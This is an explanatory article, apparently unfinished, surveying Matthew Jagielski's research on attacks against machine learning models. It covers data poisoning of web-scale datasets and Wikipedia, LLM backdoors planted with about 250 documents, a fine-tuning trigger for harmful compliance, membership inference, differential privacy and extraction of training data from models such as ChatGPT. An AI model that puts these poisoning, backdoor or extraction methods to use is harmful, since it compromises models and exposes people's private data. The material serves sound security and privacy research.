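# Matthew Jagielski on poisoning, memorization and privacy attacks against machine learning models

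## Who Matthew Jagielski is and how attacks on models are defined

Matthew Jagielski is a computer security researcher who attacks machine learning models to find out how they fail. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on a collection of examples. An attacker who can add examples to the collection can change what the model learns, and one who can only send questions to the finished model may still recover pieces of its training data or build a working copy of the model. Since 2018 Jagielski has published attacks of all these kinds, almost always with co-authors, along with methods for checking how much protection a defence really gives.

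### Career and public statements

Jagielski did his PhD at Northeastern University, where his advisers were Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, according to his homepage. His first papers, in 2018, covered data poisoning and threats to connected cars. *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) already listed Google Research as his second affiliation, and he later became a research scientist on Andreas Terzis's team at Google DeepMind.

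Jagielski has moved to Anthropic, though his homepage still lists his previous position. The date of the move is not public, but the affiliations on his papers narrow it down. In August 2025, *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović et al., 2025), a survey of data minimization, listed him at Google DeepMind. In October, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu et al., 2025) listed him at Anthropic, with a note that he had done the work at Google DeepMind. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski et al., 2026) lists only Anthropic.

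Jagielski has repeatedly published with Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Milad Nasr, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Katherine Lee. Carlini is a co-author on 11 of the 23 publications listed on ML Anthology's *Jagielski, Matthew* page. In 2023, two joint papers on auditing privacy guarantees won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS and a best paper award at USENIX Security, and a third, on extracting training data from language models, was runner-up for the Caspar Bowden award. The dblp bibliography page *Matthew Jagielski* lists him first on 11 papers up to May 2025. One of these is *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019), written with Oprea, Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and three others, on training models to be fair while keeping differential privacy. It lists its authors alphabetically, so his first place doesn't indicate that he led it.

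Jagielski has put little on record outside his papers beyond a 2020 conference talk and one blog post on model stealing from the same year. In that post, *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, Jagielski and Papernot (2020) argue that designing such an attack well requires first deciding what the attacker wants. He does not appear to have given interviews or written anything like *Career Update*, in which Carlini (2025) explained why he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, complaining that DeepMind's leadership had made security research harder to publish. The papers are therefore the main record of what Jagielski thinks, and since nearly all of them have several authors, an opinion in them belongs to the whole group.

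One of those papers, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025, with Jagielski as last author), is close to an opinion piece. It argues that large language models will change the economics of cybercrime. It values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and writing the exploit. Human effort is expensive, so criminals either work hard on one rich target or run the same crude scheme, such as ransomware, on millions of people. A model that can read each victim's files would let them tailor attacks to individuals on that larger scale.

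The researchers tried this on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A standard tool for spotting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged as passwords were real. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its flags were correct. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the standard tool, and the researchers' forecast depends heavily on prices continuing to fall.

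### Threat models

That argument depends on who the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues assume a competent criminal gang that wants profit and is short of money and staff time. They expected the models of 2025 to help a state much less, because a state already has all the staff it needs. Security researchers use the term "threat model" for this kind of description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a model secure has no definite meaning without one.

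In model stealing, an attacker recovers a model's weights or behaviour by querying it, and the kind of copy they want depends on their goal. Jagielski and Papernot give the example of a model that sorts points into two classes with a straight line and gets four of them wrong. A thief who only wants to stop paying for the service would prefer a copy that gets those four right. An attacker who wants to find weaknesses in the copy and then attack the original needs one that makes the same four mistakes. Jagielski and Papernot call the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance, and they think a defender has to decide which to prevent.

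Attackers with the same goal can also differ in knowledge and access. Wahdany and colleagues study data curation, in which a hospital, for example, uses a small private set of images only to select similar images from a huge public pool, then trains a model on the selected public images. Every attacker they consider wants to learn whether a given private image helped guide the selection, and knows the public pool, the candidate private images and the selection algorithm. One attacker sees the score the algorithm gave each public image, and another sees only which images it selected. A third can only query the finished model, and compensates by planting a few specially marked images in the public pool beforehand. Wahdany and colleagues found leaks in all three settings, but the last attack is the most demanding because it fails if the attacker cannot add images to the pool.

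The attacker already has the private image but doesn't know whether the hospital used it. That information can be sensitive, because a record's presence in a set of cancer patients reveals a diagnosis.

The largest difference in access is between seeing only a model's answers and holding its weights. An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs is called a black-box attacker. The slides for the 2020 talk *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, by Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, separate attackers who receive the model's full output, with a number for every possible class, from those who receive only the winning label. They also list limits on the rate of queries as a further restriction. Someone who has the weights faces none of these limits. They can run the model as often as they like with nobody watching, calculate how each weight affects an answer,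 and retrain the model to behave differently.

Barbero and colleagues give an example of what an attacker gains from control over the model. Chat models receive each user's text inside a template of special markers, which developers introduce only in the later stages of training. On a commercial service, the provider's software adds the markers. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change, the user controls the entire input and can enter only the markers that come before a user's message. The model then writes a user's question itself, and some of these questions are very close to examples from its later training. Barbero and colleagues note that the attack does not immediately carry over to closed models, because outsiders cannot normally control the template.

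Data can leak from places other than a trained model. Staab and colleagues distinguish six adversaries by the point at which they gain access. Five get at data directly, either as it arrives for training or for a prediction, after the first processing in either case, or in storage. The sixth can reach data only through the model. A defence against a dishonest data collector often also protects against adversaries at later points, whereas a defence built for the trained model assumes that all the earlier parties are honest. Most of Jagielski's work on privacy concerns the sixth adversary, so its results have no bearing on whether the data collector is honest.

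Attacks also differ in what they damage. Data poisoning, which means changing a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants, damages the model's integrity. Other attacks expose secret information without changing the model's behaviour. Membership inference and training-data extraction (recovering training examples by querying a model) threaten the secrecy of the data, and model stealing threatens the secrecy of the weights. The secret data isn't always personal. Barbero and colleagues, for example, worry about training data that is valuable because it gives a company's model an advantage over its competitors. Some attacks fit both categories. The planted images in the curation attack are a form of poisoning, but their only purpose is to expose secret information.

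### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data. It is less ambitious than recovering the data, but researchers use it more than any other attack to measure privacy, partly because stronger attacks often require it as a step.

The attacker gives each example a score and declares it a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker declares to be members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker declares to be members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The area under the curve (AUC) is a common summary across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

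One of the strongest methods is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and others published in 2022. The attacker trains many reference models that resemble the target, some with the example in their training data and some without it. The attacker then measures each reference model's loss on the example, which is high when the model predicts the example badly, and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models trained on the example and another to the losses of the rest. Finally, the attacker measures the target model's loss on the example and calculates how likely that loss is under each curve. The score is the ratio of the two likelihoods, usually expressed as a logarithm.

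LiRA is hard to run on language models because training the many reference models it needs takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, including Jagielski, trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion weights on public web text for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). When they trained the target in the usual way, with a single pass through an amount of text matched to its size, LiRA beat guessing, but its best AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights. On the billion-weight model, the AUC was 0.553. Repeating the text raised the AUC considerably. For a model with 44 million weights, it was 0.744 after two passes over half the text, compared with 0.620 after one pass over all of it.

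Earlier papers had reported about 0.8 for attacks that used much less compute. Hayes and colleagues doubted those figures because the tests took their non-members from text written after the model's training ended. An attack can do well on such a test by telling new text from old, without detecting membership.

Averages are a poor guide to privacy. An attack with an AUC near 0.6 may pose little risk to the average example and still expose some people. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members of a training set, one attack has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, so it is right 60% of the time. It flags 1,000 examples, but 400 of those flags are wrong, so any single flag is weak evidence of membership. A second attack finds only 10% of members but wrongly flags just 0.1% of non-members. Its overall accuracy is lower, at 55%. But it flags 101 examples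 and is right about 100 of them, which exposes those 100 people as members.

The gap widens when members are rare, as they usually are. Suppose only 1,000 of a million records were in the training data. The first attack now flags about 400,000 records, of which 0.15% are members, while the second flags about 1,100, of which 9% are members. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% is too high for confident accusations here, which is why researchers report the true positive rate at fixed, very low false positive rates.

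That measure also has a weakness, because it depends on very few examples. Hayes and colleagues warn that small differences between training runs can flip enough of them to change the result substantially. They used AUC as their main figure, mostly because it was easier to present, and also reported true positive rates at several fixed false positive rates.

### Differential privacy

Any attack shows only what one attacker managed. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006, puts a limit on every possible attacker. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs

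Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus an additive δ. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) links this directly to membership inference. Let S be the set of trained models for which an attacker would declare a certain person a member. If D contains that person and D′ does not, the left side is the attacker's true positive rate and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. So the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ.

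With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, which gives real protection. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members, and one who starts at even odds on whether someone is a member can end up at most 73% sure. With ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, and an attacker could find up to 99.97% of members at the same false positive rate, or go from even odds to 99.97% certainty. The guarantee becomes restrictive only at far lower false positive rates. At one in a million, the attacker can find at most 0.3% of members.

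These are upper bounds, so a procedure with ε = 8 may leak far less than its guarantee allows. Privacy audits are meant to measure this gap.

The δ term allows for rare failures. A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ should be well below 1/n.

How much a guarantee protects people in practice depends on two details of the definition. One is what counts as a person's data. Many systems protect single examples, so protection weakens as one person contributes more of them. If each photo is protected at ε = 1, somebody who gave eight photos is protected only at ε = 8. Abascal and colleagues show that attackers can exploit having several examples from the same person. In their setting, many users jointly train a component that turns an input into a list of numbers. The attacker sees only those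 lists and looks for the way that inputs from one user resemble each other. The attack worked even with samples from that user that were not used in training, and it worked much better with the training samples themselves.

A guarantee for M also depends on what M includes. Wahdany and colleagues recovered membership from the step that selects training data, so a hospital can leak private data even if it trains only on public images. If M is only the final training run, the guarantee does not cover that step. Wahdany and colleagues reduced the leak by making the selection itself differentially private, though they leave open how much usefulness is lost.

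## Data poisoning: who can alter training data and what it achieves

Data poisoning happens while the developer is still collecting training data, whereas most privacy attacks start with a finished model. What poisoning achieves depends on how much of the data the attacker controls and what they want the model to get wrong. An availability attack aims to make the model fail for everybody, while a targeted attack aims at one input or a handful, such as a single person's photograph. In 2020, Jagielski and his co-authors introduced attacks on a group of similar inputs. Attackers can also plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

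### Degrading a whole model

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues studied availability attacks on linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price, from a weighted sum of known values. The attacker adds invented records with values inside the normal range. Training finds the weights that best fit the real and invented records together, so the attacker searches for invented records that make the resulting predictions as inaccurate as possible.

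The attack starts from copies of real records with their answers moved towards the opposite extreme. It calculates how a small change to each copy would shift the trained weights, changes the copy in the direction that raises the model's error, retrains the model, and repeats until the error stops rising. Earlier attacks, designed for classifiers, changed only the inputs. Changing the answers as well made the attack much stronger, and in the worst case the poisoned model's error was 155.7 times that of the clean one.

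One test used a medical dataset to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. With 20% of the training data poisoned, one common type of linear model changed its predicted dose by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, by at least 139% for half, and by at least 359% for one in ten. With 8% poisoned, the predicted dose still changed by about 75% for half of the patients. Few attackers could control even 8% of a hospital's records, so the test shows how much damage poisoning can do, but not that such an attack would be easy.

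The same paper proposed a defence called TRIM. It fits a model to n randomly chosen records, where n is the number the developer believes are clean. It then measures how far every record lies from the model's prediction, keeps the n closest and fits again, repeating until the error settles. A poisoned record can survive this only if it lies close to the general pattern, where it does little harm. In most tests the final error was within 1% of the clean model's. Older statistical methods, designed for random noise, worked poorly against records that an attacker had chosen. On the house-price data, the attack raised one model's error sixtyfold, and a standard method called Huber regression then made it three times worse.

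Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Let α be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. On some subset containing a fraction 1 − α of the clean records, the best possible solution to TRIM's problem has an average error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's training loss. With one poisoned record for every five clean ones, the factor is 1.25. TRIM does not always find the best possible solution, so the proof doesn't cover every run.

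TRIM also requires an estimate of how much of the training data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that the model's error rises if the estimate is too low, because poisoned records remain, or too high, because useful clean records are discarded.

### Damaging one group

A developer would probably notice if a model's error rose 155-fold. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues looked for attacks whose damage is harder to notice. Their attacker doesn't know the model's weights or training data, but has a similar dataset and enough computing power to train a comparable model.

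The attacker chooses a group to target. If the data includes details such as age, race or education, they can define the group by a combination of these. Otherwise they run their own dataset through their own model and sort the examples into about 100 clusters, based on the list of numbers the model computes for each example just before its answer. The attacker then takes examples from the chosen group, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data. Clusters usually made better targets than groups defined by personal details. The model already processes the members of a cluster similarly, so the poisoned examples can change its answers for them without changing its answers elsewhere.

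One test attacked a model that classified photographs of faces by gender, with 7,000 clean training images. Adding 29 mislabelled photographs raised the error on the worst-hit group by 50 percentage points. Error on the five worst-hit groups rose by an average of 38.5 points, while accuracy on everyone else fell by 2.9 points, the largest side effect in any of the main tests. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, error on the five worst-hit groups rose by 61.6 points and accuracy elsewhere fell by 1.3 points.

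This kind of damage barely shows in overall accuracy. If a group makes up 1% of the test data and its error rate rises by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by half a point. The misclassified inputs are ordinary and contain no trigger that an inspector could look for. The poison consists of real examples with wrong labels, which large datasets contain anyway. The TRIM defense protected some groups better than others. In the heaviest attacks on a smaller face model, it removed all of a 48-point rise in error on one group but none of a 24-point rise on another.

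Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning algorithms have no automatic defence. Suppose an algorithm makes a separate decision for each of k groups. The smallest group has at most n/k of the n training examples, so an attacker with that many poisoned examples can match every correct label in the group with a wrong one. An algorithm that uses only the group's own data can't determine which labels are right. Real models fit this description only in part, and even the heaviest attacks never reduced a group's accuracy to zero. A developer with a carefully labelled test set could spot the drop, but only by checking the affected groups.

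Jagielski also co-authored *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022), which describes another way to harm groups. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. An attacker who blocks the network traffic of well-chosen devices can lower the model's accuracy on a target group.

### Poisoning data from the web

All these attacks require the attacker to get data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this.

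Many image datasets are too large to distribute as files, or distributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. Their publishers instead release a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the images separately. The images at those addresses can change after the list is published. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one can serve any image from the old addresses under the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and a later user see different things at the same address.

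At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on lapsed domains and controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used lists of image addresses. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it.

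The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. To estimate how many downloads an attacker could poison, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, answered every request with "not found", and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if those images made up at least half of that address's requests to the domains. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

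They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M, so that nobody else received the poison. They replaced 1,000 images, or about one in 400,000, and trained a model that matches images to text. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the researchers wanted. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded in over 90% of attempts. The researchers had picked images with suitable captions, on domains that cost $1,000 in total. The $60 figure is therefore slightly misleading, because that sum buys only the cheapest images, although it buys about 40 times as many as the test used.

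Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But AI developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot software reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes the edit just before that moment.

It is easy to predict when the snapshot software will reach an article, because it works through articles in a fixed order and at nearly the same speed each time, and Wikimedia publishes the start time. If the software reached an article four hours into the last snapshot, it will reach that article about four hours into the next. Most predictions were correct to within about half an hour.

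Carlini and colleagues combined these predictions with 18 months of data on how quickly editors undo changes. They made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Limits on rapid editing and bans on offenders would probably keep a real attacker well below that, but the estimate also allows only one attempt per article. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%.

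### Defences and their costs

A publisher can stop split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash of each image to the list. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code, so download software can discard any image that no longer matches. But most changes are not malicious, and a strict check would discard those images too. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the images that remained. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate resizing and similar changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes.

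Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a day, so that an attacker would not know when to make an edit. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, and Carlini and colleagues calculated that this change would protect about 90% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. These measures give less protection to articles that few people watch, and none against an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

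The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes after the researchers warned them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool, but it protects only the people who use that option. COYO-700M still had only perceptual hashes. MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which came out after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem.

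The researchers found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, the only real match belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none appeared malicious. An attacker who changed only a few images could have escaped this search.

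### Exposing other people's data

Poisoned examples can also make the clean data around them easier to infer. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Shokri, Jagielski and colleagues used poisoning to strengthen membership inference.

Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a ship and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. The attacker adds several copies of the photograph to the training data, all with the same wrong label. If the original is absent, the model learns the wrong label with little to contradict it. If the original is present, the model also has to fit one copy labelled "ship", which changes its output for the photograph enough for the attacker to detect. Adding copies with the correct label would make the attack harder, because the model would then recognise the photograph whether or not the original was there.

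In one case, the model was more than 99.9% confident that a photograph showed a ship, whether or not it had trained on that photograph. When 16 mislabelled copies were added to the training data, its confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if it had also trained on the original and at most 2.4% if it had not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had trained on the original.

On CIFAR-10, adding eight mislabelled copies of each target to the training data raised the true positive rate of membership inference from 7% to 59%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the 5% of images that had been hardest to identify as members, four copies raised the true positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed. With 16 copies, a simple threshold on the model's confidence worked nearly as well as LiRA, which uses many reference models.

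A similar attack works on text. Adding 64 poisoned sentences to a language model's training data cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. Jagielski also co-authored *SNAP* (2022), which uses poisoning to learn properties of a training set as a whole, such as the share of records that belong to women.

The image attack in *Truth Serum* requires the target image or a close match. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its attacker knows only what kind of record to expect, such as a form with a social security number, and adds forms containing random numbers to the training data. Each added form begins with a few words chosen so that ordinary training on it makes the model treat its random number as less likely. Training on the real form makes the true number more likely at the same time,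 so the model memorizes it as an isolated exception. In tests on language models, this method recovered up to 86% of the secrets, though the attacker needed a model similar to the one under attack to prepare the poison.

Training with differential privacy stopped the models from writing out the secrets. Al Mamun and colleagues still recovered them by measuring the model's loss on many candidate numbers and choosing the one whose close neighbours had much higher losses. Differential privacy's guarantee also covers this attack, so the attack's success suggests that the privacy settings were too loose to protect the secrets. Al Mamun and colleagues report that adding enough noise to stop the attack made the models much less useful.

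### How much poison a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, not on their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage, which implied that larger language models should be harder to attack, because they train on more text and the same percentage means more documents. Jagielski was not involved in the 2025 study.

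Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then a run of random words. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

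The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. These results make frontrunning look more practical, since making 250 well-timed edits is far easier than poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia.

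Searching the data for suspicious text may not be enough to stop such attacks. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. They wrote poisoned passages that would push the model's weights in the same direction as the secret text would. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training text was enough in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. They intended the method as a defense, so that the owner of a dataset could use the secret to prove that somebody had trained on it.

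The main objection is that planted behaviour may not survive later training. Developers put language models through a lot of further training before release, and in a smaller experiment Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule. They did not test whether their 250-document backdoor survives realistic safety training, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. One earlier study found that backdoors that made models output gibberish did survive, but its larger models had trained on unusually little text. Another found that backdoors last longer in larger models, but it did not plant them during the first stage of training.

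So 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor, but nobody has shown that they can compromise a finished assistant, and more complicated behaviour may need more. This objection is weaker for the image models that Carlini and colleagues tested, which people can use without further training, and for poisoned fine-tuning data, which is followed by less clean training. But fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how easily an attacker could infiltrate those contractors than about how to alter the public web.

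## Extraction: recovering training data and model weights through queries

An attacker can steal a trained model or extract its training data just by querying it, whereas poisoning requires influence over the training data. Recovered weights are fairly easy to verify, but researchers still disagree about what counts as memorizing a text.

### What counts as memorization

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training makes the model more likely to produce each next token of the training text, so every useful model retains something from that text, such as the spelling of common words. Researchers who study leaks need a narrower definition of memorization, and Jagielski and his co-authors have used at least three.

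In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues call a training example extractable if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. They call it discoverable if the model completes the example when given its true beginning. A developer can test for discoverable memorization directly. Outsiders usually don't know how a private document begins, so discoverable memorization is closer to an upper limit on what they could recover.

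Neither definition separates private details from stock phrases. A model may be able to recite a software licence because thousands of web pages contain it, which harms nobody. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed comparing models that trained on a document with models that did not. For a document x,

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

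Accuracy here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. The researchers trained 400 models on each of three text collections and gave each model a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models saw any given document and about 300 did not.

One collection contained near-identical notices about new stock options, which differed mainly in company name and prices. These scored about 0.04, because a model trained without one notice was still trained on others like it. A report about job discrimination, written entirely in capital letters, scored 0.65. A low score can also mean that a text is too garbled for any model to learn. The main drawback of this method is that it requires training hundreds of copies of a model, which is impractical for large commercial models.

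### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Jagielski and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-2 leaked its training data. OpenAI had trained the model, which has 1.5 billion weights, on public web pages. Many researchers had assumed that large language models leaked very little, because the models did almost as well on new text as on their training text.

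The researchers generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2 and looked for those the model could predict unusually well. One method compared GPT-2's predictions with the output of zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text is easy to predict and to compress, but if GPT-2 confidently predicts a string of random characters that zlib can barely compress, the string was probably in its training data. They picked 1,800 candidates, searched the web for them, checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help, and found 604 memorized texts. With the best combination of methods, 67% of the candidates were memorized. Sixteen of the 604 texts contained contact details of private individuals.

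Some of the leaked text appeared on only one web page, usually many times. One page repeated the same links, and the largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every tested link that appeared there at least 33 times. The smallest version could reproduce none of them without extra help.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured these effects on the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights and public training data. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of completed passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose when passages appeared more often in the training data and when prompts were longer. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65%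 when given 450.

Those percentages come from a sample that deliberately included a lot of repeated text. The researchers estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the whole training set. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

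This left a large gap between the 1% that models could complete and the 604 texts that attackers had recovered. Nasr and colleagues found that the attacks had worked far better than anyone had been able to verify. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine models with public training data, then searched the training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Each model had reproduced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences.

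When the researchers used their standard prompts on the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, only 0.02% of its output matched known web text, so it at first seemed much safer. They then found a simple but odd kind of prompt that made the model drop its conversational style and write text resembling an ordinary web page, some of it copied from the training data. Copied text appeared about 150 times as often as with the standard prompts, and for $200 they recovered over 10,000 unique training examples. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorized.

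These figures are probably too low, because the researchers could only match outputs against nine terabytes of public text. When they manually searched the web for a sample of outputs, they found nearly twice as many copies. The prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tried, but it showed that training ChatGPT to act as an assistant had hidden its memorization without removing it. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

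Carlini, Jagielski and others also extracted training images in 2023 from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise.

### Forgetting and the privacy onion effect

Models can also forget examples during training. For *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues planted canaries, examples inserted into training data to measure their leakage. They then continued training without the canaries and tested how easily an attacker could still guess them. In a speech recognition model trained on 20 copies of each canary, the canaries became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 training steps. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than canaries that had never been in the training data. Image and language models also forgot examples, though all the models forgot repeated examples more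 slowly.

The forgetting seems to depend on what the attacker doesn't know. Training normally shuffles the data at random, but when the researchers gave the attacker the full training set and its exact order, the attacker could rerun the training with and without an example and compare the results. Membership inference then stayed almost perfect long after the model had last trained on the example. The example still affects the weights, but later random updates make its effect hard to recognise. This puts the most recent training examples at greatest risk. Jagielski and colleagues warn that their tests cannot prove a model has forgotten an example, since a stronger attack might still detect it.

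A developer might instead look for the most exposed examples and remove them. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, including Jagielski, tried this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They used LiRA to find the 5,000 images whose membership was easiest to infer. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack found 1.5% of all members but only 0.1% of members among the other 45,000 images. They then removed the 5,000 and retrained, expecting the attack to find 0.1% again, but it found 0.6%.

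Some images that had looked ordinary next to the extreme cases had apparently become the new outliers. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including chance, duplicate images and the smaller training set. An example's exposure therefore depends on the rest of the data, so deleting one person's data at their request can leave someone else more exposed.

### Completing text that was not in the data

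A model can complete a long passage word for word even if the passage was not in its training data, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, including Jagielski, found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained models on web text and collected 50-token document openings that a model could complete from the first 25 tokens. Then they deleted every exact copy of those openings from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the openings. When the researchers deleted everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the openings, the new models completed about 1%.

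The filter had missed near-copies of every surviving passage that the researchers looked up, which explained why the passages survived. Those that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. To show that someone could exploit this weakness on purpose, the researchers trained models on many versions of a recent social media post, each with about half of its tokens replaced by random ones. Even a model with 500 million weights then completed the original post. A dishonest developer could use the same trick to train on the answers to a test while passing a check for exact copies.

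Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that completion is still good evidence if researchers count near-copies as training data and run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. On Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 completed unseen 10-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of what looked like memorization was ordinary prediction. Cooper and colleagues use the unseen text to set a threshold with a known false positive rate, much as in membership inference.

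Cooper and colleagues also criticise studies that count too much as memorization. One earlier method was to search for a short prompt that would make a model produce a chosen sentence, and to count success as a sign of memorization. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues showed that it worked just as well on a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, made long after the model's training ended.

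Under their stricter definition, a text is extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. A text can meet the first condition but not the second. For some books, a 50-token passage could pass the comparison even if the model had only about a 1 in 10^21 chance of producing it. The model has memorized such a passage, but no attacker could generate enough text to find it.

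### Books and alignment data

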